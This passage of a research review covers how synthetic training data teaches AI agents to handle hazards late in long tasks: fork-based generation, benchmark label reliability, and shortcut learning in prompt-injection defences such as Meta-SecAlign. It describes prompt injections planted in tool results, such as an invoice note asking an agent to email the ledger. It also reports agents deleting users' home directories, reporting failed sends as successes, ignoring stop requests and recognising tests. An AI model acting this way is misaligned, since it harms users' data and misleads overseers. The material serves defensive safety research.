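| Factual | Does the evidence support the claim? | The bank record shows 1,200 euros, and the agent reports 1,500 |
| Procedural | Did the agent make the required checks? | The user orders a payment, and the agent sends it without confirming the recipient |
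| State | Does the agent know what has happened so far? | An email fails to send, and the agent reports that it went out |

When one step seems to violate several constraints, annotators ask the questions in this order. Using a colleague's password would probably count as a goal violation because nobody authorised it, even though the problem began with a missing permission.

The benchmark tests models as judges of finished runs. They are much better at noticing that something went wrong than at finding where. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at separating risky runs from safe ones, but 36 when it also had to locate the risky steps and name the exact type of failure, even though the scoring accepted locations up to three steps off. This matters for training data because a developer must know which action to replace to correct a bad run.

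People also found some of these cases hard. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate trajectories for inclusion and disagreed on 29% of them. Wang and colleagues kept only those accepted unanimously, so the benchmark leaves out many of the borderline cases that a working agent would meet. Its runs are also shorter than the reported average of 24 steps suggests, since *AgentDoG2* counts about seven tool calls per run in the 566 trajectories it examined.

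### Training coding agents to protect users' work

Users often edit files while a coding agent is working on them. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits partway through a run. It therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

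OpenAI reports that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the models differ in much more than this training, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the improvement it caused.

Cleaning up after a long run is harder. The user may ask the agent to undo its work in a folder that may also contain the user's own changes, so the agent has to remember which changes it made. OpenAI trained its agents for this too, by mixing simulated user work into long runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 1 is best.

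| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the general test but preserved the user's work only 8% of the time in the long-run test. A good score on the general test therefore did not guarantee good behaviour after a long run. The tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

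These scores may partly reflect prompts rather than training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions additional prompting that tells the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. According to the GPT-5.6 card, earlier evaluations generally used extra prompts to prevent overwriting, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without especially cautious prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding improper overwrites, and matched it on doing so while also finishing the task.

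The training did not prevent every accident. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases where it had full access and no sandbox (an isolated area that limits what an agent can change). While trying to set up a temporary directory, it deleted the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. The agent wasn't taking a shortcut, and nothing in the history looked like a hazard, so training it to recognise danger might not have helped. Training it to check the target before every deletion would be more useful.

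OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

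### Harm spread over several steps

In a distributed hazard, no single step shows the harm. Suppose the user first asks the invoice agent to export the staff list for a headcount check. A few steps later, the user asks it to add salaries, and later still to copy the folder each week to an outside backup address. Each request has an innocent explanation, but together they set up a weekly leak of payroll data.

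The agent can't reasonably refuse the first request, since it looks exactly like legitimate work. The agent should help until the combined effect becomes clear, then decline the step that would complete the harm. A training example therefore needs ordinary cooperation early and a refusal, or at least a question, later. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* trains agents on this kind of hazard.

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 tasks that divide a harmful objective into plausible steps. They gave guard models only the task descriptions, one step at a time. No guard flagged more than 5% of tasks from the first step alone. From the full sequence, the best guard flagged 27% and the others about 15–17%.

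Not all of the tasks spread the harm entirely across steps, though. When agents using the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B carried them out, a judge found harmful behaviour after the first round in 23–34% of cases, depending on the software around the model, and over full runs in 43–64%. The judge knew the harmful objective, which makes early steps look worse, and one of the benchmark's ten attack strategies is to ask directly. Fewer than half the tasks have four or more steps. Feng and colleagues' results are good evidence that guards miss harm when it comes in pieces, but they provide little evidence about pieces separated by 50 steps of ordinary work.

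### An early rule and a later routine action

Sometimes an action at step 55 is unacceptable only because of something the user said at step 2. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* gives the example of an agent told to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. It follows this rule the first time. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume cleaning without repeating the rule, and it starts deleting emails without asking.

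GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". A pair of runs from the test described earlier counts as a GHOST event if this equals 1:

$$\text{GHOST} = \mathbb{I}[\,Y_E = \text{safe completion} \;\wedge\; Y_I = \text{unsafe completion}\,]$$

Here $Y_E$ is the outcome with the rule restated, $Y_I$ is the outcome without the restatement, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has 103 scenarios covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each scenario comes in four versions, with a short or long history and with the rule restated or not. Each model ran every version five times. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task unsafely.

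| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |

Combining a long history with a rule that was not repeated raised GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions from 1.0% to 12.4%, though neither did much harm alone. GPT-5.5's rate of GHOST events was 11.5% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), and the GHOST rate across all seven models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

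The difference between the columns is more convincing evidence than the pairing. If the two runs in each pair were independent, GPT-5.5 would complete the task safely with the rule restated and unsafely without it in about 11% of pairs by chance, given its rates of 88.7% and 12.4% for those outcomes. The "long" histories are only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. The invoice agent passes that many tokens in six or seven steps, so the prefix may not need to be very long to cause this problem.

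The risk of breaking a rule grows with repeated opportunities, as do the cumulative failure rates in *BLINDSPOT*. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* proves that if the chance of breaking the rule is at least $\epsilon$ at every opportunity, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one break in $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a 1% chance each time, the chance of at least one break over 100 opportunities is 63%. Because $n$ is the number of opportunities, not the length of the history, a long run with only one deletion has $n=1$.

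Refusing to clean the inbox would again be wrong, because the user wants it cleaned and has explained how to do it safely. The agent needs to remember the rule and ask for approval. In the GHOST experiments, using a model to find the relevant rule and put it back into the current request raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of safe completion from 47% to 76% and cut its GHOST rate from 27.8% to 3.7%. The agent could evidently follow the rule when reminded of it. Training data for this failure would need a prefix that contains the rule, not just unrelated work.

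*AgentDoG2* includes a related failure in which the harm comes from a missing action. An agent gives someone temporary access to a file and never revokes it. Every step it took may have been proper, so there is no bad action to replace with a refusal. The correct example instead adds a step near the end that revokes the access.

### Labelling the risk and the conduct separately

The AgentDoG projects describe an unsafe trajectory with three labels. The *risk source* is where the danger entered, such as a user's instruction, a tool result or the agent's own reasoning. The *failure mode* is what the agent did wrong, and the *real-world harm* is the consequence. If the invoice agent obeyed the planted instruction, the source would be the invoice, the failure would be acting on an outside instruction without checking it, and the harm would be a loss of privacy.

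All three versions of step 55 could get the same harm label, since each could end with payroll data reaching someone who shouldn't have it. A developer therefore can't use the harm label to decide which response to teach. The risk source is more useful, because it distinguishes a user's request from text in an invoice.

The categories have grown along with the tasks. The data for *AgentDoG 1.5* covered 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm. *AgentDoG2* has 18 risk sources, and the other two counts are unchanged. Its revisions cover covert manipulation of the agent's goal, violations of authority or duty, and loss of control without an attacker. Loss of control includes ignoring requests to stop and reporting failed actions as successes.

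These labels are separate from the judgment of whether the agent acted safely. *AgentDoG 1.5* calls a trajectory unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. A trajectory that contains an attack is still safe if the agent refuses, ignores or otherwise handles it properly. For example, the invoice agent acts safely if it reads the planted instruction but simply continues its original task.

Judges often get this distinction wrong. ATBench, a benchmark from the same laboratory, has 497 unsafe trajectories and 503 safe ones, and the safe ones are meant to show an agent handling a risk correctly. Llama-3.1-8B caught 89.5% of the unsafe trajectories, but its precision of 47.3% implies that it also flagged about 496 of the 503 safe ones. It may have been reacting to the presence of danger, or it may answer "unsafe" to almost everything. LlamaGuard3-8B made the opposite error and caught only 3.8% of the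 unsafe trajectories.

A developer who used the first judge to clean a training set would throw away nearly every example of an agent handling a hazard well. The acting agent most needs to imitate those examples. The remaining data would be mostly runs without hazards, plus the unsafe runs that the judge missed.

The developer also needs to record the risk in safe runs to find the good examples later. ATBench gives its three detailed labels only to unsafe runs, so its annotations don't distinguish an agent that ignored a planted instruction from one that refused a harmful request. A training set could instead label the risk source in every run that contains a hazard, and use the other two labels only when the agent did something wrong.

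## How is a hazard put into a long benign trajectory?

A developer can write a whole episode around a planned hazard, insert the hazard into a recording of ordinary work, or present it to an agent during a live run. Two other methods start from an unsafe run and replace its ending. The choice affects how closely the history resembles real work, how much each example costs to produce, and how far the developer can trust its label.

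| Method | History before the hazard | Main cost | Source of the label | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole episode | Invented | Writing every step | The plan, then a checker | Guard models and one acting agent |
| Fork a recorded benign run | Real | Finding clean recordings | The plan, then a checker that hasn't seen it | Guard models |
| Branch at the first unsafe action | Invented | Writing the unsafe run | The plan, then a checker | Guard models |
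| Run a live agent | The agent's own | Running every step | Rules and a judge, after the run | An acting agent |
| Rewrite a recorded failure | From a real failed run | Locating the mistake | A critic that reads the rewrite | An acting agent |

### Writing the whole episode from a plan

The AgentDoG projects began with this method. *AgentDoG* (2026) draws one risk source, one failure mode and one kind of harm independently for each trajectory, so rare combinations come up as well as familiar ones. It then builds a task around them, using a pool of more than 10,000 tools.

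*AgentDoG 1.5* divides the work into planning, synthesis and validation. In the planning stage, the software samples the three risk labels and some tools, and sets whether the agent will behave safely. A planner model then writes a sketch with the user's task, the sequence of steps and the point where the risk enters. For the invoice agent, the sketch might specify 60 steps of reconciliation, an instruction planted in the invoice at step 55, and an agent that obeys it.

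In the synthesis stage, models turn the sketch into messages, tool calls and tool results. One sketch can produce both a safe and an unsafe version. In the safe version, the agent may refuse, verify the information, warn the user, choose a safer action or stop. A rule checker then tests whether the tool calls have valid formats and values and refer to things that exist. After that, a model judges whether the story is coherent and whether the agent's behaviour fits the label. Intending to do something unsafe isn't enough for an "unsafe" label.

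This gives the developer full control over placement, but the 54 harmless steps are as artificial as the hazard. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students rated the realism of trajectories from an engine of this type, giving an average of 4.09 out of 5. User requests scored lowest, at 4.02, probably because simulated users tend to put all the background and constraints into one message. The students rated only synthetic trajectories, so we don't know how real ones would have scored. Li and colleagues warn against treating their data as equivalent to records of deployed agents.

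Their engine can also delay a hazard. The planner splits the episode into a setup, which creates something reusable, and a later part that depends on it. In one example, an agent creates a support group and receives an identifier for it. The user later asks it to remove someone from the group and unassign that person's tickets. The agent reuses the old identifier in a deletion command without confirming it, which queues 14 active tickets for unassignment. The setup supplies the identifier that the hazard depends on, which padding would not do. But ATBench trajectories average only about 4,000 tokens, a length the invoice run reaches at its fourth step.

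Other projects plan less of the episode. In *JANUS* (2026), models first set the user's instruction, the tools and how risky content will enter the tool results. An agent model then acts one step at a time, and a reviewer model discards any run that misses the intended risk. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model some tools and an environment, has it write each trajectory in full, then filters out inconsistent ones. This produced more than 20,000 trajectories for a guard model.

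To make training data for an acting agent, *AgentDoG 1.5* first generated a harmless tool-using trajectory, then injected a risk into a tool description, the user's query, a tool call or a tool result. A model wrote the safe response. This produced 32,787 pairs of trajectories, and the project's own guard model removed about 12%. The guard kept a pair only if the agent in the safe version recognised the unsafe content, avoided unsafe tool calls and still pursued the legitimate task where possible. Some faulty examples probably survived, since the best version of the guard classified only 78% of ATBench trajectories correctly.

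### Forking a recorded run

Injecting a hazard into an existing trajectory is more useful if the trajectory is real. *AgentDoG2* (November 2026) starts with recordings of long, harmless workflows. It chooses a *fork point*, the step at which it inserts a hazard and begins a new continuation. Several continuations of the same history, some safe and some unsafe, form a *contrastive group*.

The engine first screens out any recording that is incomplete, contains exposed credentials or shows signs that the agent has already overstepped its authority. The fork point must come when every earlier tool call has received its result and substantial work remains, so a hazard can come late in the run but not at the very end.

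A scheduler then chooses a kind of risk that the dataset still lacks and pairs it with a suitable recording that the engine hasn't used much. The planner model may add tools the risk requires, but leaves the original ones unchanged. It writes one trigger, which may be a tool result or a follow-up message from the user.

The trigger has to be subtle, with no warning banner or artificial flag. Some ATBench examples fail badly at this because they put the attack in a field called "_injected_instruction". A model could learn to spot that name without understanding the attack.

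Next, the engine simulates four continuations, one for each way the agent might respond: it acts unsafely, refuses or escalates, handles the risk knowingly while finishing the authorised work, or carries on as if the trigger weren't there. No real tools run after the fork. Separate models play the user, the agent and the tools. The model playing the agent gets neutral instructions about what to do, but doesn't see the risk category, the name of the branch or the verifier's verdict. The model playing the tools imitates the style of earlier results and has to keep track of changes, so that a record the agent deletes doesn't appear in the next search.

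This engine's data trained guard models, not acting agents. An AgentDoG2 guard reads a finished trajectory and labels it. The groups suit that task because all four trajectories in a group contain the same planted instruction, so a guard that labels a trajectory unsafe whenever it contains one will be wrong about three of the four.

An acting agent could learn from the same groups through preference training, with the shared history as $x$, a safe continuation as $y^+$ and the unsafe one as $y^-$. The developer would have to choose a safe continuation that fits the hazard, since continuing the task without comment is appropriate when the hazard is an instruction in an invoice, but not when it is a harmful request from the user.

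### The invoice run, forked at step 55

Suppose the developer has a recording of all 60 steps of the invoice job, in which nothing went wrong. The first 54 steps stay as they were. At step 55 the agent opens an invoice from an office supplier. The planner rewrites the result so that the invoice's payment notes include a request to email the full ledger to an outside address for "account verification". The agent's next action, at step 56, is its first chance to respond.

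In the unsafe branch, the agent emails the ledger and then continues with the invoices. In the refusing branch, it stops and reports the suspicious request to the user. In the third branch, it points out the request, doesn't follow it and finishes the job. In the fourth, it matches the invoice to its payment and opens the next invoice without mentioning the request.

Each branch has to pass several checks. The table gives a failure for each.

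| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Tool calls have the right format | The email tool expects a field called "to", but the agent fills in "recipient" |
| New results agree with earlier facts | The supplier's bank account ends in 41 at step 12 and in 77 at step 57 |
| The hazard is visible before the decision | The agent warns the user about the request before it has opened the invoice |
| No harm has happened yet | At step 30 of the recording, the agent already emailed bank details to the wrong supplier |

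The last failure does the most damage because one bad step in the shared history would make all three "safe" branches unsafe, and no change after step 55 could fix them. The engine therefore has to screen the recording before choosing a fork point.

*AgentDoG2* runs its checks in two stages. First, a program confirms that the original task, history and trigger are unchanged, that each tool call has one result, and that the branch ends with a complete reply. It also searches for credentials, risk codes and tool results that give away the intended answer.

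A verifier model then reads each branch separately. It is given the definitions of the risk categories, but isn't told where the fork is, which risk the planner chose or which branch it is reading. It supports its labels with exact quotations, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the trajectory. If the agent in the branch meant to be unsafe sends the ledger only to the user who asked for the reconciliation, the verifier should label that branch safe. The mismatch would show that the simulation didn't produce the intended unsafe behavior.

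The quotation check catches invented evidence but not bad judgment. A verifier could quote the email correctly and still be wrong about whether the user had authorised it.

### Why long synthetic episodes fail, and what repair saves

Every simulated step is another opportunity to use a wrong format, contradict an earlier fact or drift away from the plan. Suppose that each step has a 2% chance of such an error, independently of the others. The chance that an episode has no errors is then

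$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.98^{5} \approx 0.90$$

for an episode written from scratch and for a five-step continuation after a fork at step 55. The 2% is only an illustration, but any constant error rate would give the same pattern.

Assuming that steps are independent probably makes a long episode look more consistent than it is, because a later step has more earlier facts to contradict. A 60-step episode has 1,770 pairs of steps that could disagree. If the first 55 steps come from a real run, with just the invoice edited, only 285 of those pairs involve a newly simulated step.

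Forking also reduces the number of steps to simulate. Four separate 60-step episodes would require 240 steps, while four continuations from step 55 require 20. Computation falls by a smaller proportion, since the models still have to process some 55,000 tokens of history to write each continuation.

The earlier ATBench engine discarded trajectories that failed its checks. According to *AgentDoG2*, this leads to high rejection rates on long episodes, so the newer engine repairs faulty trajectories instead. It checks each step as it is written during the simulation, and the responsible model redoes a faulty step without affecting the earlier ones. If the verifier finds a problem in a finished branch, it sends a description of the problem to the model responsible. The description omits the intended label, which might otherwise leak into the rewritten text. The verifier then checks the revised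 branch, and the process repeats up to a fixed number of attempts.

At the same 2% error rate, a developer who finds errors only at the end and starts again each time needs about 3.4 attempts, or 200 simulated steps, to get an acceptable 60-step episode. Redoing only the faulty steps reduces this to about 61 steps. For a five-step continuation, the totals are about 5.5 and 5.1 steps, so repair saves very little. Repair saves more steps when the fork comes early and much of the episode remains to be simulated.

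Repair is also useful when a branch has the wrong outcome. A model with safety training may refuse to play the unsafe agent no matter how often the engine corrects its formatting. If the engine discarded such groups, the dataset would tend to contain too few of the hazards that models most readily refuse.

*AgentDoG2* further reduces waste by keeping any group in which the unsafe branch and at least one safe branch pass. With the 2% error rate and five-step branches, about 90% of groups would meet this standard before any repair, compared with 67% if all four branches had to pass.

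But repair can make the data less realistic. The engine corrects trajectories in which the agent writes a refusal while carrying out the unsafe action, because the refusal contradicts the action. Real agents sometimes do this, as in the patient-record experiment. A guard trained only on the corrected versions might rely too heavily on written refusals as a sign of safety. Repeated attempts also favour text that passes the verifier, including text that passes only because the verifier makes a mistake.

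### Branching at the first unsafe action

A guard that stops unsafe actions before they run has to identify which step is unsafe. AgentDoG-Step, from the *AgentDoG2* project, is a guard of this kind. Its data comes from an adapted version of StepGen, an engine that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built in *StepGuard* to produce safe and unsafe actions with the same history.

The planner writes a task and marks one action as the first unsafe one, which Zheng and colleagues call the anchor, $i^*$. If the plan has no unique anchor, the engine samples another. Models then simulate the plan, which gives an unsafe trajectory $\tau^{U}$. If the hazard is a dangerous tool result, the simulator places it before the anchor so that the agent can see it when it decides. The engine keeps everything before the anchor and simulates the rest again:

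$$\tau^{m} = \tau^{U}_{<i^*} \circ \mathrm{ReRoll}(P_{\ge i^*}, m), \qquad m \in \{\text{Refuse}, \text{Aware}\}$$

Here $P_{\ge i^*}$ is the part of the plan from the anchor onwards, and $\circ$ joins the old history to the new ending. In the Refuse branch, the agent declines the risky action. In the Aware branch, it recognises the risk and completes the task by a safe route. The group also includes a separate harmless trajectory that uses the same tools for a legitimate purpose, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the email tool itself as dangerous.

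In the invoice run, the anchor would be the email at step 56, and the shared history would include the poisoned invoice. AgentDoG-Step's engine cuts every branch into single steps and gives the guard the history and the proposed action, but not the action's result. The guard therefore receives "email the ledger" and "open the next invoice" with identical histories, so any difference in their labels comes from the action. The other steps in the group are mostly harmless, so the engine balances safe and unsafe actions when it selects training examples.

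AuraGen, an earlier method, injects risks into harmless plans instead of full runs. As Zheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't model the sequence of actions and results, so its examples can't show an agent receiving a dangerous tool result and deciding what to do next.

StepGen has two weaknesses that forking avoids. Its history comes from a simulation written to end badly, so earlier steps may already lean towards that ending. For example, the simulated agent might look up the outside address before it has any reason to. In AgentDoG-Step, the step labels are also less independent, because the plan guides whoever assigns them. A later filter checks whether the labels are consistent with the trajectory, but whoever first assigned them already knew the plan. The engine removes groups that fail the filters.

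### Letting the agent build its own history

In all the methods so far, a system other than the model being trained writes the history. This is hardly a problem for a guard, whose job is to read other agents' trajectories. But an acting agent has its own habits, such as how it phrases its notes, which files it opens and what mistakes it makes. At step 55 of a real job, its history will be full of its own text. If a different model wrote its training histories, the agent may learn to handle hazards in a context it never encounters.

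The direct solution is to let the agent do the ordinary work itself and then present the hazard. The SODA benchmark does this for testing. For training, *AgentDoG 1.5* comes closest. Its reinforcement learning has the agent act in small simulated environments that contain malicious requests or planted instructions. The agent produces every action in its history, but the method doesn't require a long run of ordinary tasks before the hazard.

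Each environment is a Python program with a limited number of states, written by a language model, and needs far fewer computing resources than a full copy of a real system. An ordinary eight-core machine can hold more than 10,000 of these environments at once, and peak memory stayed below 2.5 GB in the tests. The environments are less realistic, which the project accepts in exchange for scale. Rules in the simulator score whether the agent finished its task, but a guard model scores safety, so the guard's mistakes directly affect the reward.

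The main obstacle to using this method for late hazards is the number of steps the agent must take to reach them. If reinforcement learning needs eight attempts at the invoice hazard and each begins at step 1, the agent takes 480 steps, only 40 of which come after the hazard. The developer could instead run the first 55 steps once, save the environment and continue from there eight times. This takes 95 steps, but it works only if the software can save and copy the state of every tool, including the mailbox and the ledger.

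A live agent may also take a different route and never open the poisoned invoice. *AgentDoG2* gives the example of an agent scheduling a meeting, which might save its colleagues' free times in a separate record in one run and use them directly in another. An attack that depends on changing the saved record can work only in the first run. The project's attacking model therefore adapts its plan during the run to what the agent has produced. This makes the hazards fit the run better but gives the developer less control over how far into the run they appear.

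### Rewriting a recorded failure

*AgentDoG2* turns recordings of live agents' failures into examples for training an acting agent. One model finds the unsafe decision and marks a point at or just before it. A second model keeps the task and the entire history up to that point and writes a safer continuation, which may add a missing check or reorder the plan. A third model reviews the result for safety, consistency with the history and unnecessary refusal. The agent then learns to produce the safe action given the original history.

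Suppose the invoice agent actually emailed the ledger at step 56. The rewritten example would keep the first 55 steps and the poisoned invoice, but replace the email with a note to the user and a match for the next payment. If the agent being trained produced this failure, it also produced the steps before it, and the developer already knows that it can fail at that point. The rewrite only changes text, so it takes much less work than resetting the environment and trying again.

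The method depends on cutting the trajectory in the right place. If the cut comes before the agent opens the invoice, the example shows the agent objecting to something it hasn't seen. If the cut comes after the agent has uploaded the ledger to a public folder, refusing to send the email won't undo the harm. The *HINTBench* results showed that models are not very good at finding the right place.

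The safe alternative may also be impossible. In the version of step 55 where the agent finds a colleague's password, the rewritten step might have the agent request payroll access through an approval tool, and the critic might accept this as sensible. But nobody runs the request, so the example could teach the agent to rely on a procedure the company doesn't have. A live environment would reveal the problem at the next step.

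### How far to trust the labels

Human reviewers have checked benchmarks from two of these engines. For ATBench, five reviewers read all 1,000 trajectories and changed the safe or unsafe label on only five trajectories. They also made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, across 129 of the unsafe trajectories. For the long benchmark in *AgentDoG2*, which comes from the forking engine, three annotators kept all 1,000 safe or unsafe labels but corrected 69 labels for risk source, 73 for failure mode and 42 for kind of harm.

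These figures may make the labels look more reliable than they are, because reviewers who start with an existing label may be inclined to accept it. A smaller ATBench study provides some evidence of this. Three people independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, and their choices matched the final failure mode only 67% of the time, whereas the full review had left about 87% of those labels unchanged. Some of the difference may come from overlapping failure-mode definitions, since even careful readers would be likely to disagree about them.

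For an acting agent, the risk source matters more than the failure mode because the right response depends on the source. The independent annotators agreed with the final risk source about 85% of the time. If the risk source is wrong, the example can still teach the wrong response even when its safe or unsafe label is correct. For example, if the label wrongly names the user as the source of an instruction in an invoice, the training example may show the agent refusing a job it should have finished.

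## Can a model learn to recognise the insertion instead of the harm?

A model can learn to recognise the insertion instead of the harm. If every passage a developer inserts is harmful and looks different from its surroundings, the model can lower its training loss just by detecting the difference. It would then do well on further examples from the same pipeline, but it might miss real hazards and treat harmless oddities as dangerous. Machine-learning researchers call this *shortcut learning*. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) documents a clear case, in which a model learned to ignore whatever came last in its input, including the user's own request.

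### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer copies the invoice recording many times and has a language model add a payment note asking for the ledger to half of the copies. The added notes are in flowing prose, while the rest of each invoice is in abbreviations. An agent could learn to disregard notes that ask for company data, or to disregard notes in flowing prose. Both rules give the right response to every training example, so the loss does not favour the first.

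The flowing prose is a *splice artifact*, a trace of the editing that a model can use to detect an inserted hazard without judging harm. The training examples cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| | No trace of editing | Trace of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless passage | Untouched recordings | Missing |
| Harmful passage | Missing | Inserted hazards |

Real hazards belong in the bottom left cell. An agent that learned the rule about prose would obey a planted request written in abbreviations.

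Harmless insertions make the shortcut costly. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inserted passages are harmless, and treat the agent's response as a single choice between caution and carrying on. A model that detects only the trace can do no better than to predict caution with probability $1-q$ for every edited passage. Its average loss on those passages, in bits, is then at least

$$L(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

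The lowest average loss for a model that recognises only the insertion is zero when every insertion is harmful, 0.47 bits when a tenth are harmless, and 1 bit when half are. A model that judges the harm can bring the loss close to zero in all three cases, so even a modest share of harmless insertions favours learning to judge harm over recognising insertions.

They don't settle the question, though, because the bottom left cell is still empty. The agent could learn to be careful only when a passage is both harmful and visibly edited. To rule that out, the training set also needs some hazards with no trace of editing.

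Contrastive groups don't protect an acting agent from this shortcut the way they protect a guard model, because the agent has to choose before any of the branches exist. The preferred continuation never obeys the planted instruction, so the rule "never act on an odd-looking passage" is correct in every group.

### How the traces arise

Most traces are by-products of a convenient way to build the data. The table gives an example of each from the invoice run.

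| Trace | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change of style | A different author writes the hazard | One polished paragraph in an invoice full of abbreviations |
| Sudden change of topic | The planner chooses the risk before it looks for a recording | A stationery invoice asks about staff passwords |
| Contradiction | The simulator loses track of earlier facts | A supplier that billed in euros now bills in dollars |
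| Fixed position | The software inserts every hazard at the same place | The planted request is always the last line of the invoice |
| Hazard in the final turn | Each example stops once the agent has responded to the hazard | The newest message is dangerous in every example |
| Unfamiliar prefix | Another model did the earlier work | The agent's notes are terse, although it normally writes long ones |
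| Formatting | The editing software saves messages differently | Only the edited invoices list their fields alphabetically |

Always placing the hazard in the final turn is a particular problem for agents, because the newest message is always last in the context when an agent chooses its next action. An agent trained only on such examples has reason to be suspicious at each of the 60 steps. The developer can avoid this by including examples that stop at an ordinary step, where the right response is to match the next payment.

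If only the safety examples have unfamiliar prefixes, the agent might learn to be careful when it continues another model's work and remain careless when it continues its own. The developer can prevent this by also using such prefixes in examples of ordinary work, because the prefix then doesn't predict a hazard. Letting the agent build its own history removes the unfamiliar prefix.

Some contradictions should stay in the data because the agent needs to use them as evidence. For example, a change of bank details halfway through a run can be a sign of real fraud, and a good agent would check it.

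### Injections that always came last

*Meta-SecAlign* is a revision of SecAlign, an earlier method for training models to ignore instructions planted in outside data. SecAlign takes an ordinary request with attached data and adds an unrelated instruction to the data. For example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" Preference training then makes the model more likely to write a recipe and less likely to write an essay on yoga.

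SecAlign always placed its injections at the end of the data, which was the last message in the prompt, so a model could get every example right by ignoring the final sentence. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B learned to do this. In *AgentDojo*, an agent starts with only a system message and the user's request, so the request comes last. When a user asked the trained agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty message.

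The revised method puts the injection at the end of the data in 45% of the training examples and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a finished exchange followed by a new instruction, which has to come at the end, so the injection is still last in 55% of examples. In the other 45%, a model that ignored the final sentence would discard the word "omelette" and keep the injected question about yoga. With this change, the agent opened the landlord's file when given the same request.

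*Meta-SecAlign* also trains the model on responses it generated itself before the training. SecAlign used responses from an existing dataset, written by text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. In the new method, the model's answer to the clean request becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the injected instruction becomes the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of *AgentDojo* tasks that the Llama-3.3-70B agent completed with no attack present, combining results from several of the paper's experiments. Before any of this training, it completed 59.8%.

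| Who wrote the responses | Injection always last | Injection first or last |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| The model itself | 15.5 | 84.5 |

Varying the position added 69 points when the model had written its own responses, but only 9 when the older model had written them, so varying it was not enough on its own. Using responses from GPT-5, a stronger outside model, didn't solve the problem either. With those responses and varied positions, the agent completed 57.7% of tasks and obeyed injections more often than with its own responses (28.5% against 0.5% on InjecAgent, another test of planted instructions). A developer who has one model write safe continuations for another should probably expect similar problems.

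The 69 points overstate the shortcut's harm, because the repaired agent also did much better than the original one. A fairer estimate is the fall from 59.8% to 15.5%, or 44 points. Chen and colleagues inspected the logs and found that the original agent often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls. Their training reduced both problems, though the reason is unknown. In three other models, task completion fell by 1 to 2 points after the training.

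The security scores hid the failure. On *AgentDojo*, the agent that ignored its users had an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 1.9% for the repaired agent and 14.7% for the original, because an agent that returns empty messages is hard to hijack. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 86.3% to 82.1%, which was only a slight sign of the problem. The failure was obvious only when the agent was given ordinary tasks.

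Two further experiments tested for leftover shortcuts. One blended two to ten injections into news articles, where the trained model had never seen them. The attack success rate was 0%, down from 52.9% for the original model. The other asked the model to reword commands without obeying them. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore anything phrased as an instruction.

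Changing the injection's position still left a subtler shortcut available. In training, the data always followed the user's request, so the injection was the last *instruction* in the prompt even when it came at the beginning of the data. An agent could have fitted every example by ignoring the last instruction, but it would then have ignored its user in *AgentDojo*. The repaired agent didn't do this, but the training data alone did not guarantee it.

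The injected instruction's unrelated topic may be another trace. SecAlign and its successor draw each injected instruction at random from the same general dataset, so it rarely has anything to do with the user's task. A request that suits the task, such as an invoice stating that large payments require a copy of the ledger, lacks this trace. Attackers can also search for wording that works. On one test, an automated search still succeeded against the repaired 70B model 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign.

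These experiments trained the model on single short exchanges. It only had to learn that text in a data message has no authority, and never had to judge harm. That lesson transfers to the poisoned invoice at step 55, but not to a harmful request, which arrives in a user message just as legitimate requests do.

### Can models tell edited text from their own?

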